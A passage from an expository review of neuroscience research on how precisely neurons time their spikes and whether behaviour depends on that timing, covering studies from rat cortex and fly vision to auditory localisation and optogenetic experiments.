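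These neurons, in the touch-processing (somatosensory) cortex of the rat, typically fired at most one spike in that window. A spike count could therefore show little more than whether a neuron fired, and most of the information was in how soon the first spike came. Neuroscientists call this a latency code, and it is hard to describe as an ordinary firing rate because a single spike from one neuron provides nothing to average.

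### Films in the visual thalamus

In vision, the measured precision depends partly on whether experimenters time spikes against the stimulus or against one another. Desbordes, Jin and colleagues (2008), in *Timing Precision in Population Coding of Natural Scenes*, recorded from 45 neurons in the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eyes to the cortex. They showed anaesthetised cats short films from a camera that another cat had worn on its head, repeating each film 64 to 120 times at each contrast, high and low. The neurons fired in clusters of spikes, typically about 30 ms long, at roughly the same moments on every showing.

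The timing of a whole cluster varied between showings by 8.2 ms at high contrast and 10.9 ms at low contrast. The slope account predicts an increase at low contrast if a lower-contrast image drives the cell less steeply to threshold. But the spread of spikes within a cluster was nearly the same, 8.4 ms at high contrast and 8.5 ms at low contrast, so the cluster moved earlier or later as a unit.

An animal usually sees a scene only once, so its cortex cannot compare responses to repeated showings. Desbordes and colleagues therefore measured the relative timing of 41 pairs of neurons that responded to neighbouring parts of the image. This timing was less precise than a single cell's, but again changed little with contrast, from 14.7 ms at high contrast to 15.7 ms at low contrast. Desbordes and colleagues describe the overall precision as about 10 ms and argue that it matters because a cortical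 neuron is more likely to fire when its inputs arrive close together. They expect the relevant timescale in the primary visual cortex to be slightly longer, in the tens of milliseconds.

These recordings measured precision rather than information, so they do not by themselves give an encoding timescale. The films may also have made the neurons' timing look less precise than it can be. The camera took 25 frames a second, and even after Desbordes and colleagues sped up the playback, a new camera image appeared only about every 33 ms, with an interpolated frame in between. Drugs had also paralysed the cats' eye muscles, which removed the rapid image shifts that eye movements normally cause. If precision follows the speed of the stimulus, faster input might have produced finer timing. Earlier experiments had found visual neurons with a jitter of only 1 ms when the stimulus drove them strongly.

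### Pitch and timing in birdsong

Most of this research concerns the senses, but neurons that control movement may also use precise timing. In *Millisecond-scale motor encoding in a cortical vocal area*, Tang, Chehayeb and colleagues (2014) recorded from four Bengalese finches as they sang, in a premotor area whose neurons connect directly to the motor neurons of the vocal muscles. A finch sings the same syllable hundreds of times with small variations, and the researchers tested whether the spikes in the preceding 40 ms predicted these variations.

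They split the renditions of each syllable into two groups, such as higher and lower pitch, and measured how much information the spikes carried about which group the next rendition would belong to. Perfect prediction would require 1 bit. The spike count over the full 40 ms carried 0.009 to 0.020 bits, depending on how they formed the groups, which was indistinguishable from zero. The information grew as they narrowed the time bins, reaching 0.134 to 0.162 bits at 1 ms, the finest resolution they could analyse reliably. That is roughly enough to pick the right group two times out of three. Among one neuron's patterns of exactly three spikes, those with shorter gaps tended to precede higher-pitched renditions.

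Timing therefore provided about ten times as much information as the spike count. The figures are averages over 41 of the 125 combinations of recording and syllable, because the others had too few renditions for a direct calculation. Tang and colleagues note that in sensory systems, timing often provides only about twice as much information as the count.

They analysed all 125 with a different method, which measures the distance between two spike trains by the changes needed to turn one into the other. Adding or deleting a spike increases the distance by 1, and moving one increases it by q for every millisecond. When q is zero, only the counts matter. The value of q that best separated the groups had a median of 0.3 per millisecond, which corresponds to a timescale of about 3 ms. Timing outperformed counts in far more cases than the reverse. However, a control with randomised spike times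 showed that timing did better more often than expected by chance only when the groups were based on pitch, loudness and a third acoustic feature together. With any one feature alone, the result did not reach statistical significance.

A songbird's vocal muscles can reach peak force less than 4 ms after activation, so they could plausibly turn such small timing differences into sound. But Tang and colleagues did not alter the spike times to see whether the song changed. These muscles are also much faster than most mammalian skeletal muscles, so the result is weak evidence about the timing needed to move, say, a human arm.

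### Precision by cell type

Even within one patch of cortex, some kinds of neuron are more precise than others. Russo, Stanley and Najafi (2025), in *Spike reliability is cell type specific and shapes excitation and inhibition in the cortex*, analysed recordings from 1,851 mouse and human cortical neurons in slices. As in the 1995 experiment, drugs blocked the synapses and each cell received the same fluctuating current repeatedly, though usually only three times. Russo and colleagues counted how often a spike in one repetition fell within 1 ms of a spike in another, and subtracted the matches expected by chance.

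Inhibitory neurons that contain the protein parvalbumin were more reliable than excitatory neurons and other kinds of inhibitory neuron. Human neurons were less reliable overall than mouse neurons, perhaps because they are larger.

Cells with shorter membrane time constants tended to be more reliable, with a correlation of −0.61. The slope account explains this. Russo and colleagues scaled each cell's current in proportion to the smallest current that would make it fire. In a simple leaky membrane, that would bring V∞ to the same multiple of the threshold in every cell, so the voltage would cross threshold more steeply in cells with shorter time constants.

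An earlier paper, *The frequency dependence of spike timing reliability in cortical pyramidal cells and interneurons* (Fellous, Houweling and colleagues, 2001), reported a similar contrast in rat prefrontal cortex cells injected with oscillating currents. Excitatory pyramidal cells fired most reliably when the current oscillated at 5 to 20 Hz, while inhibitory interneurons remained reliable up to about 50 Hz.

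The lower precision of excitatory cells may even be useful. Russo and colleagues simulated a neuron that received 20 inputs. Inhibitory inputs suppressed the neuron more strongly and sharply when they arrived together than when they were spread out. When 20 excitatory inputs arrived together, they produced exactly one spike, and adding more inputs did not produce more spikes. With a spread of 10 ms, the excitatory inputs produced several spikes, and the number of spikes grew with the number of inputs. Some jitter therefore let the neuron's firing rate reflect how many inputs were active. The effect depended on the model's settings, but it suggests that one circuit could combine precisely timed inhibition with excitation that works more like a rate code.

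### From the slice to the working brain

Precise spike timing is easier to observe in a slice than in a living brain, because the experimenter controls the input and the brain's background activity is missing. London and colleagues estimated that this activity makes the voltage in rat cortex vary by 2.2 to 4.5 mV from trial to trial, around ten times the noise in the slices. In the worked example, that much noise increases the jitter for the steep approach from 0.3 ms to 2.2–4.5 ms. For the slow approach, the noise exceeds the 1.5 mV by which the steady current would clear the threshold, so the cell would fire at largely random moments and a jitter estimate is no longer meaningful.

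But background activity also opens channels in the membrane, which shortens the time constant and lets the voltage follow faster changes. Gutkin and colleagues cite simulations in which neurons with such background activity responded precisely to inputs of up to 200 Hz, well above the limit in their own model.

Injected current also bypasses the synapses, which often fail. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that a spike triggers transmitter release at a synapse between two large pyramidal cells about 50% of the time in a slice, but only about 10% of the time in a living animal. *Thalamocortical synapses in the cat visual system in vivo are weak* models a visual cortical neuron and finds that unreliable synapses make its voltage fluctuate more, and make it fire more often, than reliable synapses with the same total strength.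 Each spike would closely follow a steep rise in voltage, but random synaptic failures would shift those rises from trial to trial. The spikes may therefore be precisely timed relative to the cell's input but not relative to the stimulus.

Nolte and colleagues tested how these sources of variability combine in a detailed simulation of a piece of rat somatosensory cortex, with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million unreliable synapses. They saved the state of the network and restarted it twice with different random numbers. Within 20 ms, the voltages in the two runs were more than half as far apart as in unrelated runs. When they removed the randomness and added a single spike to one run, the runs still diverged, but more slowly. The simulated cortex was therefore chaotic, as London and colleagues had argued for real cortex.

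Even so, input from the thalamus made neurons fire at times repeatable to within milliseconds. The connections within the cortex, which amplified small differences during spontaneous activity, briefly helped the shared input overcome them. However, a shorter account of the work, *Interplay of synaptic noise and chaos determines limits of cortical reliability* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2018), reports that synaptic noise left substantial variability in the spike times, and that the responses diverged about as quickly as spontaneous activity did.

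The simulation suggests how London and colleagues could be right about the noise in the cortex while precise timing remains possible. Their calculation fits periods when no input from outside the cortex makes many neurons act together, but a sudden touch sends a volley of input that can briefly dominate the noise. The strongest evidence that this happens in real brains is the 5 ms timescale for whisker position, which comes from recordings in living rats. The spike times in those recordings carried information despite failing synapses and background activity.

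## The case for sub-millisecond timing

The finest timescales measured in the sensory cortex are around 2 ms. Most evidence for timing below 1 ms comes from neurons closer to the sense organs, especially in hearing, where the stimulus changes within a millisecond. But one of the clearest results comes from a vision experiment with a slowly changing stimulus.

### A motion neuron in the fly

Flies use a small group of motion-sensitive neurons to keep a straight course, turning to counter any rotation of the scene. One of these neurons, H1, responds to horizontal motion over a wide field of view. In *Neural Coding of Natural Stimuli*, Nemenman, Lewen and colleagues (2008) recorded from H1 outdoors, in a wood. They held a fly still with wax, mounted it on a motor and rotated it at speeds modelled on real flight paths, but halved to keep the recording stable. The speed changed slowly compared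 with the duration of a spike, with 99.9% of its power below 30 Hz.

One five-second stretch of motion was repeated 100 times. After one reversal of direction, the first three spikes had jitters of 0.72, 0.81 and 1.22 ms. The interval between the first two spikes varied by only 0.21 ms, so the two must have tended to come early or late together.

To measure information, Nemenman and colleagues divided each 25 ms of the response into bins, which turned it into a word made of zeros and ones. They then estimated the entropy of the words, a measure of variety in which n bits correspond to 2ⁿ equally likely words. The information about the motion is the variety over the whole flight minus the variety that remains when the motion is the same:

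information = total entropy − noise entropy

Narrow bins allow far more words than an experiment can sample, so Nemenman and colleagues estimated entropy by counting coincidences. A hundred repetitions contain 4,950 pairs. If five of those pairs matched and all words were equally likely, there would be about 1,000 words, or 10 bits of entropy, even though the experimenters had seen fewer than 100 of them. Real words are not equally likely, so they used a Bayesian method that starts by treating all entropy values as roughly equally plausible. They used most of their computing effort to check that the method was not biased on their data.

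The estimated information doubled as the bins narrowed from 25 ms to less than 1 ms. Narrowing them from 2 ms to 0.5 ms or less raised the estimate by nearly 30%. That is almost one extra bit in the time a fly takes to react to motion, enough to distinguish almost twice as many motions. The finest bins were 0.2 ms, but the equipment timed spikes with an error of 0.05 to 0.1 ms, which may have hidden some of the gain at that resolution.

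At finer resolution, the interval between two spikes also indicated the shape of the motion, and their arrival time indicated when it happened. Nemenman and colleagues took responses that looked identical in 2 ms bins, with one spike in each of two successive bins, and sorted them at 0.2 ms. The intervals in their examples ranged from 1.8 to 3.8 ms. Depending on the interval, the typical motion was a smooth change of direction, a long turn one way or a more complicated series of reversals. When the interval stayed the same but the pair of spikes shifted by a fraction of a millisecond or more, the reversals shifted too.

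This is an exception to the usual pattern, in which the encoding timescale is only a few times finer than the fastest changes in the stimulus. A 30 Hz wave takes 33 ms per cycle, more than 60 times the 0.5 ms resolution that still added information. One possible reason is that the bright light and large, fast rotations drove H1 steeply to threshold even though the motion changed slowly. Passing clouds provided a small test of the effect of light. Some spikes came later when clouds drifted past, so some of the apparent noise in H1 was a response to the clouds. The brighter half of the trials also carried slightly more information, although its median brightness was only 3% higher.

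A decoder with 0.5 ms timing could extract the additional bit, but the experiment did not test whether that bit improves the fly's steering.

### Locating sounds

Animals' behaviour shows that they use very small time differences in hearing. A sound from the right reaches the right ear slightly before the left, by a gap called the interaural time difference. *Microseconds Matter* (Carr and MacLeod, 2010) gives the range of useful differences as about 600 µs (0.6 ms) for humans and 150 µs for gerbils. Humans and barn owls can both distinguish directions about 2° apart. If the time difference grows with the sine of the angle, moving a sound 2° from straight ahead changes it by about 21 µs for a human. *Identification of the Smallest Perceivable Interaural Time Differences* (Thavam, 2018) reports a search for the conditions in which people detect the smallest differences, with average thresholds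 of 7.0 µs for nine trained listeners and 17.7 µs for 52 untrained ones.

Natural sounds differ between the ears in loudness as well as arrival time, so an animal could locate them without using timing. Cochlear implants, which stimulate the auditory nerve electrically, let experimenters control the timing. Rosskothen-Kuhl, Buck and colleagues (2021), in *Microsecond interaural time difference discrimination restored by cochlear implants after neonatal deafness*, gave precisely synchronised implants to adult rats that had been deaf since shortly after birth. The rats learned to tell left from right using time differences of about 50 µs between the ears, close to the normal threshold.

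For the brain to compare arrival times, its neurons must first preserve them. They do so by phase locking, which means firing at a particular point in each cycle of the sound wave. A neuron need not fire on every cycle, as long as its spikes fall near the same phase when it does. A common measure of phase locking is vector strength, which is 1 if every spike comes at exactly the same phase and 0 if the spikes are spread evenly over the cycle. For a tone of frequency f and a normally distributed jitter σ,

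vector strength = exp[−(2πfσ)²/2]

At 1,000 Hz, the vector strength is 0.82 with a jitter of 0.1 ms, 0.29 with 0.25 ms, and practically zero with 1 ms. The same jitter reduces vector strength more at higher frequencies. Kempter, Gerstner and colleagues report in *Temporal coding in the sub-millisecond range* that barn owl neurons one step beyond the auditory nerve lock to tones of up to 8,000 Hz. At that frequency, even a jitter of 0.03 ms would reduce the vector strength to 0.32.

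Spikes from the two ears then meet at coincidence detectors, neurons that fire most when inputs from both sides arrive together. In mammals, these neurons are in a part of the brainstem called the medial superior olive. Carr and MacLeod explain that they fire less when inputs from the two ears are out of step than when only one ear is active. The neurons therefore do more than add up their inputs, and one ear's spikes cannot easily substitute for the other's.

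Jeffress proposed in 1948 that axons of different lengths act as delay lines. If a sound reaches the right ear 0.2 ms early, the neuron that fires most is the one whose signal from the right ear takes 0.2 ms longer to arrive than its signal from the left, because the two then arrive together. In a row of neurons with different delays, the position of the most active neuron would indicate the time difference. Anatomists have found this arrangement in the barn owl but not in mammals, as Encke and Dietz (2022) note in *A hemispheric two-channel code accounts for binaural unmasking in humans*. They favour the idea that the mammalian brain compares overall activity in its left and right hemispheres. Inhibition may also help set the delays. De Santis and Antonietti, in *Spiking Neural Network Models of Interaural Time Difference Extraction via a Massively Collaborative Process*, note that neurons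 in the medial superior olive lose their coding of time differences when a drug blocks their inhibitory input.

Both accounts depend on coincidence detection, so they require about the same precision in the incoming spikes. In both, the detectors convert the time difference into a pattern of firing rates, which neurons further along can use without needing microsecond precision themselves.

### Microseconds from slower cells

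Carr and MacLeod give the coincidence detectors membrane time constants of 0.3 to 1.5 ms, compared with 10 ms or more for most cortical cells. Even 0.3 ms is more than ten times the smallest time difference humans can detect.

Averaging explains much of the gap. Suppose 100 axons each deliver one spike at about the same moment, with independent jitters of 50 µs. A membrane with a time constant of 2 ms loses only 5% of its charge in 0.1 ms, so over the volley the voltage is close to a running count of the spikes that have arrived. Now suppose the neuron fires when the count reaches 50. Any single spike may be 50 µs early or late, but the 50th of 100 always comes near the middle of the volley. Its standard deviation is about

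1.25 × 50 µs / √100 = 6.3 µs

With 400 inputs and a threshold of 200, it is 3.1 µs. The slope explanation from cortical slices is equivalent, since inputs that arrive close together drive the voltage past threshold very steeply.

As with firing rates, shared errors limit the benefit. If all 100 axons also shared an error of 10 µs, the output jitter would be about 12 µs, and adding more axons could not bring it below 10 µs. The spikes must also arrive in phase, which is hard to arrange. Kempter and colleagues cite delays of 2 to 3 ms between the owl's ear and the neurons they modelled. For a 2,000 Hz tone, a difference of 0.25 ms is half a cycle, so inputs with random delays would largely cancel.

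They showed that a simple learning rule could solve this problem. Their model neuron had a membrane time constant of 2 ms and began with 50 weak inputs whose delays varied between 2 and 3 ms. A synapse grew stronger if its spikes arrived at about the time the neuron fired, and weaker if they arrived more than 3 ms later. After 50,000 cycles of the tone, only three inputs were left, with delays of 2.25, 2.28 and 2.80 ms. The first two delays are nearly equal and the third is about one 0.5 ms cycle longer, so the spikes arrived roughly in phase. Each input had a jitter of 50 µs, and the output had a jitter of 42 µs. Averaging three independent, perfectly aligned inputs would have reduced the jitter to 29 µs, but these inputs were still slightly out of phase.

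Kempter and colleagues estimated that the next stage, which combines several hundred signals, could reach a precision below 10 µs. The same group modelled that stage in *A neuronal learning rule for sub-millisecond temporal coding* (Gerstner, Kempter and colleagues, 1996). In the model, synaptic potentials 250 µs wide produced spikes accurate to 25 µs, provided the inputs were synchronized. The learning rule could select matching delays from both ears.

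Slow membranes can produce precise spikes, but coincidence detectors have fast membranes because telling whether two volleys arrived together is harder than timing an output spike. At 2,000 Hz, a membrane with a time constant of 2 ms still holds 78% of its charge when the next cycle arrives, so inputs from different cycles add up. With a time constant of 0.3 ms, it holds only 19%. Carr and MacLeod attribute the speed to potassium channels that open just above the resting voltage and shorten the time constant. The channels also counteract any input that rises slowly enough for them to open, so the cell responds mainly to sudden, synchronous input.

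### Sound envelopes in the brainstem

The envelope of a sound, the rise and fall of its amplitude, changes more slowly than the individual pressure waves and carries most of the information needed to recognise speech. In *Precise spike-timing information in the brainstem*, Scholes, Coombes and colleagues (2025) asked how precisely neurons in the cochlear nucleus, the first brain region to receive signals from the ear, represent the envelope. They reanalysed older recordings from 336 of these neurons in 42 anaesthetised cats.

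The cats had heard tones that grew louder and softer at a regular rate, usually between 50 and 2,550 times a second. All the neurons responded best to tones above 3,000 Hz, where their spikes follow the changes in loudness rather than the individual sound waves. Scholes and colleagues gave a program one spike train from a neuron and one example of the same neuron's response to each rate of loudness change. The program chose the example whose spike times best matched those in the spike train. To vary the time resolution, they smoothed the spike trains over 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 ms and kept whichever gave the best results.

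The best resolution was most often 1 or 2 ms. The study tested nothing finer than 1 ms, so it supports millisecond timing but doesn't show whether finer timing would have helped. At 10 ms, the program could still identify slow modulations, but its performance fell faster as the modulation rate increased.

The study's program did best on modulations below 200 Hz in 84% of cases, and often at the lowest rate tested. Vector strength had suggested that many of these neurons specialise in modulations of 200 to 500 Hz, which matter little for speech. The measure can be misleading because some neurons fire several precisely timed spikes at different phases of each slow cycle, which lowers the vector strength even though the pattern repeats reliably. For one such neuron, the program identified modulations below 400 Hz almost perfectly. It did considerably worse on simulated spikes with the same firing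 rate and vector strength but otherwise random timing, so precise spikes carried information about a slower signal, as in the fly.

Single neurons carried less information about modulation as the sounds grew louder, although people perceive modulation well at most sound levels. Groups of the ten best neurons of certain types lost much less of this information between 30 and 70 dB. The brain may therefore need to combine precise spikes from several cells, but the recordings cannot show whether it does.

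### Hearing with the timing removed

A recording can show that spike times contain information, but the animal might do just as well with firing rates alone. Testing whether timing is necessary requires removing it and seeing what gets worse. In a living auditory nerve, it is impractical to blur the spike times without changing anything else.

Saddler and McDermott (2024), in *Models optimized for real-world tasks*, varied the precision of spike timing in simulation. They modelled the 32,000 nerve fibres of each ear and used the spikes as input to artificial neural networks. A filter in the model's hair cells sets the highest frequency to which the fibres can phase-lock. They trained networks with the normal cutoff of 3,000 Hz, which matches recordings from animals, and with cutoffs of 1,000, 320 and 50 Hz. Lowering the cutoff blurs the spike timing but hardly changes the fibres' average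 firing rates. They trained each network from scratch, so it could learn a strategy that relied on rates.

The networks learned to locate natural sounds in noise, to recognise which of 433 people was speaking, and to identify which of 794 words the speaker had said. For each task and cutoff, Saddler and McDermott averaged the results of ten network designs. They also tested the networks in experiments that psychologists had done on people, and compared the networks' patterns of success and failure with those of the people.

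| Task | Loss when the cutoff fell from 3,000 to 50 Hz | Where most of the loss occurred | Cutoff most like human listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating sounds | Average error grew by 6.4° | Below 1,000 Hz | 1,000 Hz |
| Recognising voices | 10.5 percentage points | Below 320 Hz | 320 Hz or higher |
| Recognising words | 2.1 percentage points | Below 320 Hz | 320 Hz or higher |

Sound localisation needed the most precise timing. By the vector-strength formula, locking to a 1,000 Hz tone with a strength of about 0.3 allows at most 0.25 ms of jitter, while the same strength at 320 Hz allows nearly 0.8 ms. Word recognition barely suffered even when phase locking was limited to 50 Hz, presumably because the pattern of firing rates across fibres was enough to identify most words.

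The comparison with people matters because a network could need something that human listeners do without, or the reverse. People are worse at recognising a familiar voice when its pitch is shifted. The shift affected networks with a 50 Hz cutoff much less, which suggests that people use phase locking to hear pitch and depend on it to recognise voices. Networks with the normal 3,000 Hz cutoff could detect time differences of about 20 µs in tones of up to 2,500 Hz, whereas people lose this ability by about 1,500 Hz. Making the networks process each ear separately for longer, with some loss of timing on the way, removed this advantage without making them any worse at locating natural sounds. The human brain may similarly discard some of the timing in the auditory nerve because it would gain little from keeping it.

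These results show only what was necessary for the networks. A network with better training or a different design might achieve human-like hearing with less precise timing, or might benefit more from precise timing. Testing ten designs reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. The case for voices also lacks a known mechanism. Coincidence detectors compare timing between the two ears, but Saddler and McDermott acknowledge that nobody has found a circuit that extracts phase-locked timing from one ear alone.

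### Special circuits or ordinary neurons

Researchers who accept this evidence can still disagree about whether it applies to the rest of the brain. Cariani and Baker (2025), in *Survey of temporal coding of sensory information*, think it does. They find evidence of temporal codes in nearly every sense, in both vertebrates and invertebrates, and describe millisecond and sub-millisecond resolutions as common. They also trace such codes to properties that almost all neurons share. Neurons tend to fire when their input rises, and a stronger input makes them fire sooner. On this view, any excitatory input could produce a timing code, and researchers simply looked for these codes in hearing first.

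But Cariani and Baker themselves say that establishing a code requires causal evidence. The best such evidence comes from unusual hearing circuits, which have very fast membranes, separate dendrites for each ear and, at least in birds, finely adjusted axons. Scholes and colleagues note that neurons in the cochlear nucleus can follow envelopes of hundreds of cycles per second, but neurons further up the auditory pathway are mostly limited to a few tens.

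The averaging example suggests that the precision depends more on the input than on the cell. A membrane time constant of 2 ms did not prevent microsecond precision, and a membrane with a 20 ms time constant would lose even less charge during a volley. Isolated cortical cells can also fire with less than 1 ms of jitter when the current rises steeply. In hearing, many inputs arrive within a fraction of a millisecond of one another, but London and colleagues' recordings from anaesthetised rats suggest that such volleys are rare in the cortex. H1 is evidence that a slow stimulus can evoke sub-millisecond timing, but it is a single type of cell in an insect. The evidence therefore supports sub-millisecond timing in some early sensory pathways, but gives little reason to expect it throughout the cortex.

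Even where the brain does use microseconds, a model may not have to advance in microseconds. Saddler and McDermott's networks received spike counts in bins of 0.1 ms, yet some detected differences of about 20 µs. A small shift in arrival time changes how many of the thousands of spikes fall into each bin, so the counts preserve it. Halving the bins to 0.05 ms made almost no difference. (The simulated ear itself ran at 0.01 ms before they reduced the resolution.)

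A model can also leave out the spikes. Encke and Dietz calculated the similarity of the signals at the two ears, and the shift between them, directly from the sounds. With a few parameters fitted to each experiment, the calculation explained 98% of the variation in human thresholds across eight studies, most of which tested how well people detect a tone in noise. A brain model could calculate the time difference in the same way and pass it to later neurons as firing rates. It would not reproduce how the coincidence detectors work, but the rest of the model might need only their output.

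## Whether the brain reads out the timing that spikes carry

Precise spike timing matters in a functional model, which only has to do what the brain does, if later neurons and ultimately behaviour depend on it. A model of hearing, for example, can leave out individual spikes if it still passes the right result to later neurons. If later neurons only count spikes, as in the lion and chameleon example, a model could shift each spike by a few milliseconds and still behave almost exactly like the original.

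### Staggered pulses in the cortex

In *Millisecond-scale differences in neural activity in auditory cortex can drive decisions*, Yang, DeWeese and Otazu (2008) implanted pairs of electrodes in the auditory cortex of rats. The rats could distinguish simultaneous pulses of current at two nearby sites from pulses staggered by as little as 3 ms. Because the current went straight into the cortex, the rats could not have relied on the specialised timing circuits of the ear and brainstem.

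*Differences in sensitivity to neural timing among cortical areas* (Yang and Zador, 2012) compared several areas and found limits from 1 ms in the barrel cortex to 15 ms in the visual cortex. An earlier conference abstract (Yang and Zador, 2010) reported that rats could learn to detect timing differences of 15 ms in the visual cortex but not 5 ms, so the limit there probably lies between the two. The abstract put the barrel cortex limit below 1 ms.

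These limits are close to the encoding timescales for the same senses. For touch and hearing, the limits are slightly finer, so later circuits seem able to use all the timing information that the cortex encodes. The limits also depend on experience. Rats with clipped whiskers were at first worse at using fine timing in the barrel cortex, but training partly restored the ability.

But the experiments show what rats can learn to read out, which may differ from what they normally do. Panzeri and colleagues give the example of an animal that needs millisecond timing to tell two very similar textures apart, but might ignore that timing when the textures are very different, because spikes measured over tens of milliseconds already distinguish them. A pulse of current also makes many cells around the electrode fire almost at once, and London and colleagues' recordings suggest that such closely synchronized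 firing may be rare in natural cortical activity.

It is also unclear what the rats were detecting. The first pulse may excite or inhibit the tissue that the second one reaches, so the gap between them could change the total number of spikes, and later neurons could solve the task by counting. But some circuit would still have to convert a 1 or 3 ms difference in timing into a different spike count, and a model of that circuit would need to be about as precise. *Synchronization Across Sensory Cortical Areas by Electrical Microstimulation* reports that rats distinguished synchronous from asynchronous stimulation of visual and somatosensory cortex in both hemispheres. Interference within one patch of tissue is a less likely explanation for that result.

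An animal can be sensitive to spike timing even if it integrates spikes over a long window. Doron, von Heimendahl and colleagues (2014), in *Spiking Irregularity and Frequency Modulate the Behavioral Report of Single-Neuron Stimulation*, stimulated single neurons in rat somatosensory cortex and varied the pattern of spikes. Their analysis suggested that the rats combined evidence over a few hundred milliseconds or more. If the rats had only counted spikes over that time, the pattern should not have mattered, but they detected irregular spike trains more easily than regular ones. When the stimulated cells were probably excitatory, the rats also detected lower firing frequencies more easily than higher ones, which is hard to explain if the animal responds only to the rate.

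### Light in the olfactory bulb

Electrodes give researchers little control over which cells fire. Optogenetics gives them more, because they can add light-sensitive channels to chosen kinds of neurons and then make those neurons fire with light. Much of the work on timing has used the olfactory bulb, where signals from the nose first enter the brain. Nerve fibres from the nose converge there on small clusters called glomeruli, which an odour activates in sequence, at intervals of 10 to 200 ms. Rebello, McTavish and colleagues (2014) found in *Perception of Odors Linked to Precise Timing in the Olfactory System* that mice could detect differences in the timing of glomerular activity down to 13 ms, close to the shortest of these intervals.

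Timing can also alter what a mouse perceives. The review *Olfactory Optogenetics* describes an experiment by Chong and colleagues, who activated groups of glomeruli with light and then changed either which groups they activated or when. Delaying some groups relative to others changed what the mice perceived, and the size of the effect depended on how they changed the timing.

Gill and colleagues used holograms to aim light at selected neurons in the olfactory bulb. According to Panzeri and colleagues, mice detected the activation of a small group of neurons more easily when the neurons fired within about 10 ms of one another. A commentary, *Probing Olfaction in Space and Time* (2020), explains that the method let Gill and colleagues separate the effect of spike timing from that of firing rate. This is causal evidence that timing, specifically synchrony, affects behaviour, but mice may use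 different cues to detect artificial activity than to identify a smell.

Synchrony probably helps because inputs that arrive together are more likely to make the next neuron fire. A talk abstract in World Wide's *Timing Precision* describes a test of this in freely moving mice. Researchers used light to drive excitatory cortical cells with random patterns, and these cells fired with a precision of several milliseconds. The cells they excited in turn, which were probably inhibitory, fired even more precisely. In the researchers' model, this improvement came from a disproportionate response to coincident spikes. Spike timing can therefore become more precise across a synapse.

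Timing information does not always survive in the same form, however. *Texture is encoded in precise temporal spiking patterns in primate somatosensory cortex* reports that fewer neurons carried texture in their spike timing at each successive stage of cortical processing, but the resolution was no coarser in those that still did. The timing information may have been lost, or later neurons may have read it out and converted it into firing rates.

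### When spikes and choices agree

To find out what spike information an animal uses when its brain isn't being artificially stimulated, researchers can check whether it tends to choose correctly when its spikes indicate the correct stimulus. They call the strength of this link intersection information and use it to determine the intersection timescale.

In this invented example, a rat touches a rough or a smooth surface on each of nine trials and reports which it felt. One program guesses the surface from a neuron's spike times, and another guesses it from the neuron's spike count.

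| Trial | Surface | Decoded from spike times | Decoded from spike count | Rat's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rough | Rough | Rough | Rough |
| 2 | Rough | Rough | Smooth | Rough |
| 3 | Rough | Smooth | Rough | Rough |
| 4 | Rough | Smooth | Rough | Smooth |
| 5 | Rough | Rough | Smooth | Smooth |
| 6 | Smooth | Smooth | Rough | Smooth |
| 7 | Smooth | Smooth | Smooth | Smooth |
| 8 | Smooth | Smooth | Smooth | Smooth |
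| 9 | Smooth | Rough | Smooth | Rough |

Both programs are right on six of the nine trials, so spike times and spike counts encode the surface equally well. The rat is also right on six. It chooses correctly on five of the six trials where the spike times indicate the correct surface, and on one of the three where they indicate the wrong one. It is right on two-thirds of trials whether the spike count indicates the correct surface or the wrong one. The rat's choices are therefore correlated with the information in the spike times but not with the information in the count.

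One simple measure is the share of trials on which the decoded surface and the choice are both correct, which is 5/9 for spike times and 4/9 for the spike count. Two unrelated sources that are each right two-thirds of the time would both be right on 4/9 of trials, so the overlap between the count and the choice is no greater than expected by chance. Real analyses use many more trials.

Zuo and colleagues applied this approach to rats judging textures with their whiskers. Panzeri and colleagues report that the rats did better on trials when neurons in the somatosensory cortex encoded the texture correctly in millisecond-precise spike times. Spike counts over tens of milliseconds were much more weakly related to the rats' choices.

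The relationship is still a correlation. A burst of attention might make a neuron's spikes more precise and also improve the rat's choices, without the spike times affecting those choices. Some critics have objected that later neurons couldn't read the delay before a first spike, because they have no signal marking when the stimulus began. Panzeri and colleagues reply that later neurons could compare the spike's timing with that of other neurons' spikes, and that this relative timing accounts for behaviour well.

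Engineer and colleagues compared how well rats could distinguish pairs of speech sounds, on average over many trials, with how well a program could distinguish the responses of a population of neurons in the auditory cortex. Spike times measured to 10 ms predicted the rats' performance better than spike counts did. This is weaker evidence than Zuo and colleagues' because averages cannot show whether the neurons and the rat make errors on the same trials. *Disruption of Early or Late Epochs of Auditory Cortical Activity* reports that mice discriminate speech sounds less well when researchers disrupt cortical activity in either an early or a late period. Disrupting the activity changes the number of spikes as well as their timing, so this result does not show that the timing itself matters.

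### Tasks that may need only a rate

Luna and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by studying monkeys that compared the frequencies of two vibrations on a fingertip. Firing rates in the somatosensory cortex, measured over several tens of milliseconds or more, matched the monkeys' performance better than millisecond spike timing did.

The difference between the tasks is a plausible explanation. A whisker moving across a rough surface sticks and slips in brief, irregular events, and the timing of spikes after each event may help to identify the texture. A steady vibration keeps the same frequency throughout. If neurons fire more as the frequency rises, a later area can tell which of two vibrations is faster by counting spikes, and counting for longer makes the comparison more reliable.

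The studies also differ in species and method, so the explanation is unproven. But method alone is unlikely to explain the conflict. Engineer and colleagues compared average performance, as Luna and colleagues did, and Panzeri and colleagues cite two other studies of the somatosensory cortex in which a similar comparison favoured precise timing.

Spike timing sometimes carries information that the animal does not use. *Neural Responses in the Primary Auditory Cortex of Freely Behaving Cats* reports that spike timing clearly distinguished clicks repeated 12.5 times a second from clicks repeated 16.7 times a second, but the cats, which had not specifically learned this distinction, did not reliably act on it. The researchers suspected that the cats could have done so with the right training, which is also a reason for caution about the limits found in trained rats.

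Experiments that vary the stimulus can show that the nervous system uses timing, but not where it does so. In *Distinct millisecond-scale click-train patterns evoke discriminable behavioral and neural responses*, human listeners distinguished click trains that had the same average interval but different millisecond patterns, so their brains must register more than the average click rate. But neurons early in the auditory pathway might detect these patterns and pass the result on as a firing rate, as coincidence detectors do with the time difference between the ears.

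A fast decision does not by itself show that the brain uses precise spike timing. Resulaj, Ruediger and colleagues (2018), in *First spikes in visual cortex enable perceptual discrimination*, controlled how long the visual cortex of mice was active and found that the animals needed 40 to 80 ms of activity to discriminate between images. Most of the neurons involved fire no more than one spike in that time, so the animal could hardly rely on averaging a single cell's rate. It could still use which cells fired, or how many, without using exactly when they fired.

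### Shifting spikes in a trained network

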